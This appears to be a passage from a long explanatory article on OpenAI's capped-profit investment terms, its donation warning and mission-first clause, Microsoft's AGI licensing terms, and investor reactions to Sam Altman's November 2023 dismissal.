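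The later the money arrived, the less of it the nonprofit would receive. With fixed caps, $725 billion of a single $1 trillion payout would go to the nonprofit. After three increases the nonprofit would receive $525 billion, and after eight it would get nothing beyond its own small claim. So if OpenAI had built AGI and become immensely profitable within a few years, the cap would still have achieved most of what the founders intended. Kahn thought this was the one case in which Microsoft would turn out to have "settled far too cheaply". If the same success had taken until the 2030s, investors and employees could have kept nearly all the money.

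This also helps explain why outsiders found the nonprofit's stake hard to value. In 2024 Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law program at UCLA, inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits. Under the terms Schizer described, no single percentage could be right, because the nonprofit would receive about 2 percent of the money up to a threshold that kept changing, and all of it afterwards.

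OpenAI called three experts to rebut Schizer. One of them, Daniel Hemel, had found that 92 percent of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also cited the charitable trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania and owns the Hershey chocolate company, a business much larger than the charity. Hemel's evidence answers the suggestion that OpenAI's structure was improper in itself, but not the complaint about the annual increase, because a charity can own a large company without agreeing that other people's claims on it will grow by a fifth every year.

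A better defense is that the nonprofit needed Microsoft's money. Nadella testified that Microsoft took the risk "when no one else was willing", and the nonprofit's residual would have been worth very little if OpenAI had run out of computing power. This justifies offering Microsoft good terms on its new $10 billion, but it is a weaker reason for raising the caps of people who had already invested, since they had accepted fixed caps when they bought and were not putting in any more money. OpenAI may have needed their consent to the 2023 deal, or may have wanted to keep its employees, whose stakes were also capped. The trial accounts do not show who asked for the increase or what OpenAI got for it.

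### What the increase meant for investors

The increase was a concession to anyone who already held a capped claim. If it applied to the first round, as The Economist's wording implies, the University of Michigan's maximum payout would have risen from $2 billion to $4.1 billion after four increases, or 207 times its investment, without the university doing anything.

The annual increase was less clearly good for new investors. Someone investing in 2024 or 2025 would probably have wanted the same increase, and might have got it, but would also have had to share OpenAI's profits with older holders whose claims were growing. If the new claim went into the pool that received 49 percent of profits, each increase in the other holders' caps would have delayed full payment for everyone in the pool. Giving the new investor an earlier place in the payment order would have come at someone else's expense.

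An investor valuing such a claim has to estimate how much profit OpenAI will distribute, in which years, how much the older claims will have grown by then, and what inflation will add to them. A buyer of ordinary shares can do without these forecasts. Small changes in timing alter the valuation a good deal.

The parties also end up bargaining over OpenAI's valuation, because a capped claim is a larger percentage of a less valuable company. GeekWire found in court filings that during the 2025 restructuring talks, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. At Goldman's figure, a full payment of $110.4 billion to Microsoft would be 31 percent of the company. At $177 billion, the order of payment would give Microsoft about half. Each bank's estimate favored its own client, though that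 doesn't prove that either bank chose its number for that reason.

Investors reportedly disliked the cap itself, but none appears to have objected publicly to its annual increase. Existing holders had no reason to, since the increase raised the most they could receive. Musk's lawyers and his expert attacked the increase in court on behalf of the nonprofit.

In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Garrison Lovely argues that if investors really pushed to abolish caps that were growing at 20 percent a year, they must have thought OpenAI's potential profits were still enormous. He finds it hard to believe that the complexity of the structure bothered them more than the caps did.

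That is persuasive for the early investors. One increase would have raised Khosla Ventures' cap from $5 billion to $6 billion. Without a cap, and before dilution, its original 5 percent stake would have been worth $25 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation. A 20 percent increase was small compared with the growth of a company that had tripled in value in a year.

The argument is weaker for late-stage investors. A fund that bought at a $260 billion valuation and hoped to triple its money would have stayed well below even a 7-times cap, and the annual increase would have raised the cap further. Such a fund had more to fear from older claims that grew on a schedule and from its own place in the order of payment. The October 2025 recapitalization abolished the caps, so at most one annual increase took effect.

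## The warning to treat an investment as a donation

The cap and the order of payment determined how OpenAI would divide its profits, but its contracts did not require it to make a profit or pay one out. OpenAI said this in a colored box at the top of its investor documents and advised investors to think of their money as a donation.

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes a version of the notice from 2018. In it, OpenAI called the investment high-risk and warned that investors could lose the money they put in and "not see any return". It advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", explaining that it was difficult to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

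The warning opens with the risk that OpenAI fails and ends with what might happen if it succeeds. If AGI made most goods nearly free, or if governments shared out its proceeds, a large fortune might buy little that other people did not already have. Wealth could instead matter more if machines did most of the work and wages collapsed, because people who owned assets might be the only ones with a good income. OpenAI did not predict either outcome.

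An investor who took the remark seriously would have had to put a number on it. Take the invented odds from the discussion of the cap, with a 15 percent chance of getting back 4 times the money and a 5 percent chance of reaching a 10x cap. Suppose OpenAI reaches the cap only by building AGI, and that a dollar in that world is worth m of today's dollars to the investor. The expected return is then

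0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 × m = 0.6 + 0.5m times the money.

When m is 1, the result is 1.1, as before. If money loses nine-tenths of its usefulness (m = 0.1), the result falls to 0.65, and the investor would do better to keep the cash. If money becomes twice as useful (m = 2), the result rises to 1.6. The investment breaks even when m is 0.8, but no fund has a method for estimating m.

heise online's *Investments are donations* treats the remark about money as the explanation for the whole warning, and rules out the possibility that OpenAI might fail or make no profit. That is too narrow. The notice begins with ordinary loss, and the paragraph that follows it allows for a company that never makes a profit.

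### Where the notice appeared

The 2018 version comes from a term sheet (a summary of the terms on offer) for the future OpenAI LP. Altman sent it to Musk on August 31, 2018, according to Courthouse News' *Elon Musk claims Sam Altman 'stole a charity' in OpenAI feud*. OpenAI announced the company more than six months later. In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that its employee and investor paperwork started with "big purple boxes". The later version names OpenAI Global, LLC instead of OpenAI LP, and Crouse reports that the donation line was still in the operating agreement in September 2025. OpenAI also displayed the warning on its website while, as heise online pointed out, it wanted to become an ordinary profit-oriented business.

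Not every contract opened with the donation line. OpenAI's April 2023 agreement for Aestas, LLC, the company that held employees' stakes, opens with a box marked "IMPORTANT". The box includes the paragraph on mission and profit but not the lines about risk, donations or the future of money. OpenAI may have left them out because employees mostly contributed work rather than capital. The public scan of the agreement is only partial, so the lines could appear elsewhere in it.

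### No obligation to pay

Under the paragraph on profit, the nonprofit's mission came first, and OpenAI might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. It could put "any or all" of its cash flow into research, development and related expenses without owing its investors anything. In 2019 OpenAI added that only directors with no financial stake in the company could vote on payouts to investors and employees, so the people deciding on payouts had nothing to gain from them personally.

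Young technology companies seldom pay dividends either, and their shareholders rarely mind, because reinvested money should make the shares more valuable. A cap weakens that reasoning. If OpenAI was worth $100 billion, it might either pay everything out or reinvest it and be worth $300 billion ten years later. Ignoring dilution, an investor with Khosla Ventures' original terms would receive $5 billion either way, but ten years later if OpenAI reinvested. An ordinary shareholder with the same stake would receive $15 billion by waiting. The 20 percent annual increase in the cap, if it applied to the first round, would have solved this problem by raising the $5 billion cap to about $31 billion over ten years, allowing the investor to collect the full $15 billion.

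OpenAI could choose to reinvest money instead of distributing it, but it had much less discretion over whom to pay once it made a distribution. Each holder was then entitled to its share in the agreed order. The Aestas agreement also mentions distributions that the company was "required" to make. When members left, they had to sign away their legal claims against the company, but they could keep any claim over a required payment that it had withheld through gross negligence or willful misconduct.

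### The limits on leaving

An investor who does not expect a payout for many years will want to be able to sell. The Aestas agreement made that difficult:

- **Transfer.** A member needed the company's prior consent to sell any part of a stake. This covered indirect sales too, such as when a part-owner of the member sold out. The seller had to satisfy OpenAI's lawyers that the sale would cause no regulatory trouble, and had to pay the company's costs.
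- **Withdrawal.** A member could not withdraw without consent, which the company could refuse for any reason.
- **Payment.** A member who did withdraw received no money for it. The member kept a right to future distributions but lost the other rights of membership.

The company could force a withdrawn member to sell its stake at fair market value at any time, but the member could never require a buyout.

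Some of the harshest clauses applied only to employees. OpenAI could require people to withdraw once they stopped working there, and they then lost the units they had not yet earned. Anyone who failed to sign the release of legal claims within 60 days lost all their units, including those already earned. These cancellations did not apply to stakes that never had to vest (be earned over time), so an outside buyer's units were probably safe.

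Other grounds for removal applied to every member. The company could remove a member whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be materially adverse to its interests. It could also remove a member with more than ten beneficial owners, unless it had agreed to a higher number. That rule would cover many vehicles that pool several people's money.

These terms mattered to professional investors as well as staff, because the agreement's rules on transfer and withdrawal also applied to the members of Aestas Management Company, including funds that had bought employees' stakes. Investors who put money directly into the business signed other contracts and may have had better terms.

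The consent rule also applies to uncapped equity. In a notice still on its website in 2026, after the caps were removed, OpenAI warns that any transfer of its equity without written consent is void.

### Ordinary warnings and unusual ones

Most of what OpenAI told investors would have been familiar to anyone who had put money into a startup or a venture fund.

| OpenAI's term | Usual practice in startup and venture fund papers |
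|---|---|
| High risk, possible loss of everything | Standard |
| No regulator has approved the stakes, and they are not registered for public sale | Standard |
| No transfer without consent | Common |
| No withdrawal, and no payment on leaving | Common, but a fund normally winds up after about ten years |
| No promise of distributions | Common in startups; a fund normally passes on what it earns from sales |
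| No obligation ever to seek a profit | Very unusual |
| Advice to view the money as a donation | Almost unheard of |
| Doubt about the future role of money | No ordinary equivalent |

The unusual terms would have troubled a pension fund's lawyers most. In the United States, people who manage private-sector pension money must by law invest it prudently and solely for the benefit of the plan's members, so they cannot give it away. OpenAI's advice to treat the investment as a donation did not legally make it a gift, since the buyer still received a claim on profits. But if the money were lost and the pensioners sued, their lawyers would cite that advice first. A careful manager would want to document why the fund expected a return despite the warning. A sovereign fund, which invests a government's money, would have a similar problem with its finance ministry or parliament.

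The lawyers might have spent longer on the transfer and tax clauses than on the warning. Owners could not transfer a stake in Aestas if doing so would turn the company's assets into "plan assets" under US pension law, which can happen when pension plans own a quarter or more of a class of stakes. Private fund agreements often include this clause, which limits pension money but doesn't ban it. Aestas was also set up to be taxed as a partnership, so its owners could owe tax on profits they had never received. Pension funds and foreign governments normally avoid owning an operating business in that form because they can lose their tax exemptions. To prevent this, they often put a corporation between themselves and the business, which they don't need to do when they buy shares in a corporation.

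Institutions could still invest on these terms. The University of Michigan put $20 million into the first round, and if OpenAI described its paperwork accurately, the university's copy began with the warning in a purple box.

### Whether anyone heeded it

The notice gave OpenAI a strong defense against disappointed investors. Chan Loui, the UCLA specialist in nonprofit law, writes that OpenAI made its structure "crystal clear to investors", and cites the donation line as proof. An investor who sued because OpenAI had never paid a return would have to overcome the warning on the first page of the contract. American courts also give less weight to a company's optimistic forecasts when specific warnings accompany them. But a warning about the future does not excuse a lie about present facts, such as false revenue figures.

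Altman described the notice more strongly than its wording supports. *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* (Courthouse News) reports that he assured Musk in an email of March 6, 2019, that investors knew they should never expect a profit. The Verge (2026) adds that he pointed Musk to the "purple box below". But a cap of 100 times their money would be unnecessary if investors expected no profit. Five days after the email, OpenAI announced that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. An investor could accept both the warning and the forecast by treating the investment as unlikely to succeed but very profitable if it did.

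At the trial, Musk used the notice against the company. He testified that he had read the headline about a donation but not the fine print, and asked whether anyone would expect the two to contradict each other. The headline seems to have reassured him that OpenAI was still a charity. Because this testimony helped his case, it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2018. But it illustrates how the wording could mislead donors about the company's purpose while warning investors that they might not see a return.

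No investor appears to be on record complaining about the notice or dismissing it. The closest comment comes from Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money. He testified in his employer's lawsuit that when he reviewed the term sheet, he thought "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic". Birchall may have been reviewing it for a possible investor, since Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the capped-profit company and that Musk had not wanted it.

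Khosla has talked about the risk but apparently not about the warning. He told Joaquin, in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (2024), that he had not asked his own investors' permission, and that he had apologized to them, calling the deal high-risk and saying it "makes no sense". That comes close to the first half of OpenAI's notice. But he also said he had figured that if the technology made a profit, "somehow we'd make a return", so he saw the investment as a gamble rather than a donation.

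The sums involved suggest that most investors also expected a return. Chan Loui cites an estimate that OpenAI attracted more than $20 billion under the capped structure, about 146 times the $137 million in cash that OpenAI says it received as donations. If investors had been willing to give their money away, OpenAI would not have needed to set up a company to raise it.

Investors may still have taken the warning seriously. A professional investor who believes a deal will probably fail asks for better terms, and OpenAI justified the first round's 100x cap by the size of the risk. The warning also mattered less as long as OpenAI consented to sales and new buyers kept paying higher prices.

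Investors who had signed the notice could still ask for different terms later. An investor who knew about a clause can hardly claim that OpenAI hid it, but can refuse to put in more money until the clause is gone. New investors had not agreed to anything. Reuters' *OpenAI sees $11.6 billion revenue next year* (2024) reported that the September 2024 round, of about $6.5 billion, took the form of convertible debt, a loan that can turn into equity, rather than a simple purchase of capped stakes. Unlike a donor, a lender normally expects either the equity or the money back.

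## The nonprofit's power to put its mission before profit

The donation warning was only advice, but the same box also contained a binding mission-first clause. Under this clause, the company's duty to the nonprofit's mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In 2019 OpenAI wrote that all its investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

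### How the clause worked in law

Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement reduce or eliminate the duties of care and loyalty that its managers would otherwise owe to members. Its limited partnership law, which governed OpenAI LP in its first years, gives partners the same freedom. Neither law lets the parties remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one side from exploiting a gap in the contract to deny the other what both had clearly agreed to. But a court can't use the covenant to override a written term, and OpenAI's contracts expressly put the mission above profit.

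Without the clause, the people running OpenAI would have had two conflicting duties. The nonprofit's directors controlled the company through OpenAI GP, and as directors of a charity they had to serve its charitable purpose. The company's manager would also have owed a duty to the investors, who could have sued over a decision to give up profit for safety. Not For Private Gain (2025) points out that the operating agreement avoided this conflict by giving the company the same duties as the nonprofit.

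Directors of an ordinary corporation don't have this freedom. The two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, wanted to run it largely as a community service, and they adopted a share plan to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever changing that. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down the plan, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy that openly sought not to maximize the corporation's value for shareholders. An OpenAI investor with eBay's complaint would probably have lost, because OpenAI's contract required the company to put its mission before profit.

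Cases like this are rare because courts seldom second-guess business decisions. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that managers of ordinary companies can give up some profit for the public good if they do so modestly or only occasionally. Law professor Paul Weitzel, quoted by Carrier Management (2023), thought OpenAI's investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, partly because the law gives all companies broad latitude.

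The lack of a vote was a bigger loss. Shareholders can normally vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors could not, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. Investors in other technology companies also lack real voting power. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. But Zuckerberg would lose a fortune if he ruined Meta, whereas OpenAI's independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

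### Choosing and dismissing the management

According to Fried and Reiter, the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation made its directors its only members, so only they could elect or remove a director. Through OpenAI GP, they could also appoint and dismiss the company's chief executive without asking investors.

A fund might have invested mainly because it trusted Altman. The board could remove him, as it did in November 2023, and a successor might hold back each new product for an extra year of safety testing while competitors took the customers. The fund would have had no vote on the decision and probably no claim in court, because the contract allowed the board to put the mission first. It could have threatened to stop investing or to finance Altman's next company, and both threats work better when the company needs the investor's money.

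The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never did so, and the 2023 agreements left the right out. Microsoft therefore had less formal power over the board when it invested its largest sum, $10 billion, than when it invested its first $1 billion. One director could not have outvoted the rest, but would normally have heard about a dismissal before it happened.

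### Voting on payouts

Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts, or on any other decision in which the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. No more than a minority of the directors could hold stakes at a time.

Venture funds usually put their own partners on startups' boards, and startups often give other directors shares so that they gain when the shareholders gain. OpenAI, by contrast, treated a director's stake as a conflict of interest.

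On a board of six, at most two directors could hold stakes, leaving the other four to vote on a payout. If approval took a simple majority, two of those four could block it. If OpenAI had earned $20 billion more than it needed to stay competitive, those two directors could have kept the money in the company, and the board could then have spent it on safety research that no customer would pay for.

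Because their contracts allowed this, the investors would have had little to sue over unless the company already owed them a distribution or had paid other holders out of order. They might have persuaded the directors that nobody would finance OpenAI again if it never paid anyone. That is a good argument when a company needs new money, but a company with $20 billion to spare may not need any.

### Helping a rival

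The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The aim is to avoid a race in which neither side has time for safety precautions. A typical trigger, according to the Charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organization, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors".

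For an investor, the commitment would take effect at the worst possible time. The earlier example, with invented odds, had a 15 percent chance of getting back 4 times the money and a 5 percent chance of reaching a 10x cap. Suppose that OpenAI can reach the cap only by getting close to AGI. At that point there is a probability s that a suitable rival is ahead, and that the board helps it and pays investors nothing. The expected return is then

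0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 × (1 − s) = 1.1 − 0.5s times the money.

If s is one in five, the investor's expected gain is zero. If s is one in two, the investor can expect to get back only 0.85 times the money invested. This calculation somewhat overstates the cost of the commitment, because a company that loses the race to AGI might not have reached the cap anyway.

An investor's options depended on how the board helped the rival. Large investors usually have a right to approve major transactions such as mergers, and Microsoft had that right. It could probably have blocked a merger that paid it nothing, regardless of what OpenAI had written in 2019. But the board could instead have told its researchers to stop training new models and advise the rival. That would not have required a merger or a sale, so investors might have had nothing to approve.

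### Declaring that AGI had arrived

Microsoft had a license to use OpenAI's technology, but not its AGI. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). By 2023, OpenAI said on its website that the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI (CryptoSlate, *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). The exclusion also covered other commercial terms, according to the wording quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2023).

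Microsoft had reason to worry about the board's power to declare a model AGI, because it was building OpenAI's models into its office software, search engine and Windows. If OpenAI's next model could do most office jobs and the board declared it to be AGI, Microsoft's customers would want it, and OpenAI could sell it to them directly or license it to Google.

Willison describes the clause as making Microsoft's rights "null and void". The CMA, which reviewed the agreements, describes an exclusive license with an exception for certain technology, including AGI. By that description, Microsoft would have kept the older models, which would still have been useful but soon out of date.

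OpenAI's definition of AGI required a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and economists could argue for years about whether a given model did. If the contract left that decision to the board, a court would probably have asked only whether the board had decided in good faith.

Microsoft seems to have obtained better protection in 2023. Willison quotes a report by The Information that, under that year's agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion, which fits the known caps of $92 billion for Microsoft and $13.3 billion for the first round. The board therefore had much less discretion than OpenAI's website suggested, because OpenAI could not have cut Microsoft off until its technology could generate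 enough profit to pay Microsoft in full, whether or not it had actually paid.

The other investors had no license to lose, but they had reason to worry about the nonprofit's control of AGI. Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The nonprofit might have offered AGI to the public at a subsidized price, or handed control of it to a government. A venture fund would then have had a claim on the profits of a company that no longer controlled its best product. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined a version kinder to investors, which Willison also quotes, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays investors their capped return and ends the relationship, and they have "no legal recourse".

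### What Microsoft could block

Microsoft also had some formal power. Michael Wetter, its head of corporate development, testified at the Musk trial that it had at one point contributed 98 percent of the capital in the for-profit company. On cross-examination he acknowledged that this gave it effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, GeekWire reports. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reports that, by Wetter's account, all the limited partners had rights over major decisions. That suggests the investors held the rights as a group, and that Microsoft's were effective because of its size. A small fund would have had the same right on paper but could hardly have blocked anything alone. Some people who bought employees' stakes had no say, because under the OpenAI agreement for Aestas, a buyer whom the company had not admitted as a member could not vote on company matters.

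Microsoft's approval rights, which Musk's lawyers argued amounted to control, only let it block decisions. Microsoft could probably have stopped OpenAI from selling itself to Google, but it could not use these rights to keep a chief executive in office, order a payout or bring a product to market. Wetter said that Microsoft had never rejected a request. That may mean the rights had little effect, or that OpenAI never proposed anything Microsoft would have refused.

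Microsoft's informal power was greater. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had for years been its only supplier of computing power. The CMA also says that in early 2023 OpenAI proposed a partnership with another software company, whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. OpenAI discussed the proposal with Microsoft, and the partnership did not go ahead. But by 2025 OpenAI had found new investors and other suppliers of computing power.

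The CMA's view is more reliable than either company's because the regulator read internal documents from both. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, and later gave examples of Microsoft using its leverage. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring and had its own reasons to complain. Microsoft admitted that it had held material influence since 2019, but the admission carried little risk because it was too late for the CMA to act on influence acquired that long ago.

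In private emails in 2022, Microsoft's Nadella told colleagues that it made no sense to spend so much money and "not have control of destiny," according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, a report from the trial. He was complaining about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI and did not mention the mission-first clause. He proposed a new agreement that would give Microsoft OpenAI's technical know-how. Microsoft then invested $10 billion without a board seat, so he evidently thought that access to the technology was enough.

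### The case for putting investors second

The fullest defense of the nonprofit's power is the open letter Not for Private Gain (April 2025). Its signatories include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and ten former OpenAI employees. They argue that OpenAI's goal was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only one way to do so. Competition and the prospect of enormous profits would eventually give the company a reason to risk everyone else's safety. OpenAI's founders foresaw this and made the profit motive legally subordinate to the mission. That duty would be useless if it gave way whenever it reduced profits, because it was meant for exactly that situation.

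In December 2024 OpenAI complained that its structure did not allow the board "to directly consider the interests" of the people financing the mission. The letter's signatories answered that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so helped the mission. It would often have had good reason to, since a charity that treats its backers badly will struggle to raise more money. The structure only barred the board from favoring investors at the mission's expense, and the signatories thought OpenAI now wanted to remove that limit.

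OpenAI's other argument was that its competitors could offer investors a familiar structure. The signatories accept that nonprofit control put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, but say OpenAI chose to accept it. In their view, the best reason for the public to care whether OpenAI or a rival builds AGI first was that OpenAI had a legal duty to humanity and its rivals did not, and OpenAI would lose that advantage by removing the duty. For the same reason, they think no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. They compare such a sale to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

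Jill Horwitz, a law professor and Chan Loui's colleague at UCLA, told Transformer that OpenAI had "very carefully structured" its contracts to protect the nonprofit's control. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), which the two wrote with Ellen Aprill, describes OpenAI as a set of entities built to advance a charity's legal purposes. They think the press was wrong to treat it as another technology giant.

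The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it held its charitable assets, could enforce those purposes. Either could take the directors to court for neglecting the mission. This further weakened the investors' position, because giving in to them could expose the board to a state lawsuit, while sacrificing their money for the mission carried very little risk.

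The professors doubted that enforcement would work. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warn that regulators have depleted budgets, and that even a carefully designed structure fails if the directors neglect their duty. Horwitz told Transformer that when sums like $150 billion are at stake, "the law has a way of getting weak". Although the legal power was real, an investor could reasonably have bet that nobody would use it.

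### A duty that investors could not price

Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, object to OpenAI's design mainly because nobody can measure how well a director is serving humanity. Investors can use profit to judge and reward directors, but a company can't write an incentive plan for benefiting society. Fried and Reiter call directors like OpenAI's "agents without principals" because they answer to nobody. Many critics expect such directors to give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter think they may also go too far the other way, harming investors without helping the mission.

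Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars, though other troubles also affected its shares in those years. Unilever then overrode the board by giving the Israeli partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

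OpenAI is the only other company Fried and Reiter know of whose directors are so free to override investors. Two cases are too few to establish how often such boards fail, and the Ben & Jerry's board worked quietly for about 20 years. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss. But their comparison does answer a point made at the Musk trial, where Daniel Hemel cited the charity that controls Hershey as a precedent. They argue that the charity and Hershey's other shareholders want much the same thing, but OpenAI's board might decide that its mission requires it to stop selling its best product.

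Investors can accept this kind of risk if they can estimate it. Suppose a fund hopes to triple its money in ten years, but each year there is some chance that the board makes a decision that wipes out the investment. If the chance is 1 percent a year, the expected return is 2.7 times the money. At 5 percent it is 1.8 times, and at 10 percent it is barely more than the fund put in. The Charter gives no basis for choosing among these figures, and there was no group of similar companies whose history could provide one.

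An ordinary board's duty to act in the company's best interests is also vague, but investors routinely price it, largely because they can replace directors who interpret it badly. Anthropic gives its investors a similar safeguard. A body that does not answer to them has a say in how the company weighs profit against its mission, but a large enough majority of stockholders can remove it. OpenAI's investors had no such power, which helps explain their objection. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who has advised on AI financing, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors.

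Microsoft dealt with the problem by contract, replacing an undefined threshold for AGI with one of about $100 billion. Smaller investors could not negotiate such terms and had to guess how the board would use its powers. They had very little evidence to go on until the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

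## The firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

At noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board told Altman that he was no longer chief executive, and announced it immediately. GeekWire found in court filings that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had called Nadella and Scott at Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman. She had known since the previous evening, because the directors wanted her as interim chief executive. Helen Toner, a director, testified that the board took no input from Microsoft or any other investor, according to Lopatto.

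The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI, while Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo came from outside. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. Sutskever had written a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", Piedmont Exedra reports. Former directors gave similar reasons at the trial, citing concerns about Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The dispute was about Altman's conduct rather than anyone's returns, and the CMA concluded from internal documents that it was unrelated to Microsoft.

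| Date | The board | Staff and investors |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | Dismisses Altman and appoints Murati | Brockman and several researchers resign |
| Saturday, November 18 | Keeps to its decision | Major investors press for a reversal; Microsoft prepares a new company |
| Sunday, November 19 | Replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch | Microsoft announces late at night that it is hiring Altman and Brockman |
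| Monday, November 20 | Keeps to its decision | Most employees threaten to move to Microsoft; venture funds take legal advice |
| Tuesday, November 21 | Agrees to take Altman back and replace most of its members | Microsoft publicly offers a job to anyone at OpenAI |

### What investors stood to lose

The dismissal came in the last stages of a share sale. Thrive Capital was leading a group of investors who planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, mainly from employees, at an $86 billion valuation. The Information reported that the sale was likely to close in December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or thought the price would fall.

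The sale would have confirmed a large gain for the venture funds that had bought in April at a valuation of $29 billion. A stake that cost $10 million in April was worth about $30 million at the new price, leaving aside dilution and any effect of the cap. The gain was still only on paper, and it depended on buyers who had agreed to pay for a company run by Altman.

The investors had no seat on the board and no vote on the dismissal, and Microsoft's approval rights did not cover the choice of chief executive. Mathews (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that the April purchase had given the venture funds a share of future profits but limited leverage and no control.

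Microsoft was in a much safer position than the funds because it had a license to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that ran it. On Friday Nadella wrote in a statement that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" (Microsoft, 2023). He later told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". At the trial he said he had been trying to reassure customers that the technology would survive even if OpenAI did not.

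A venture fund had only its claim on OpenAI's profits. If Altman and the staff moved to Microsoft, the customers and future products would probably follow, leaving the fund with a capped claim on a company with few staff or customers. Mathews wrote that Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and the staff would leave the other investors "holding the bag". On Monday the funds were therefore trying to undo the board's decision and block Microsoft's plan.

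### Pressure, a new company and talk of a lawsuit

On Saturday, major investors pressed the board to reverse its decision, according to Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy, in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*. By Sunday, Microsoft, Thrive, Tiger Global and others were also looking for replacement directors. Candidates included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, relays this from Bloomberg and other outlets, which cited unnamed sources. The board appointed Shear that evening, rejecting appeals from both employees and investors, as Axios' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman* (2023) noted.

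Microsoft had meanwhile prepared an alternative. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman was on a board call, so Nadella asked him to call afterwards and said he had "one idea". According to court documents reported by GeekWire, Microsoft's lawyers had drafted papers by 8:25 that evening for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the Washington state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

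Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, as Nadella confirmed in a deposition. That sum, nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, would have covered the employees' salaries and unvested equity. Nadella called the plan "definitely not my preferred thing". He thought the worst outcome was for the staff to join a competitor, and at the trial he said that Microsoft had "wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

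Two people with direct knowledge told Mathews that some venture firms were exploring legal action. One believed that several firms would contribute, but it was unclear what they would accuse the directors of. These reports deserve some caution, because a fund that hopes to change a board's mind benefits when the directors read that it has hired lawyers, whether or not it means to go to court.

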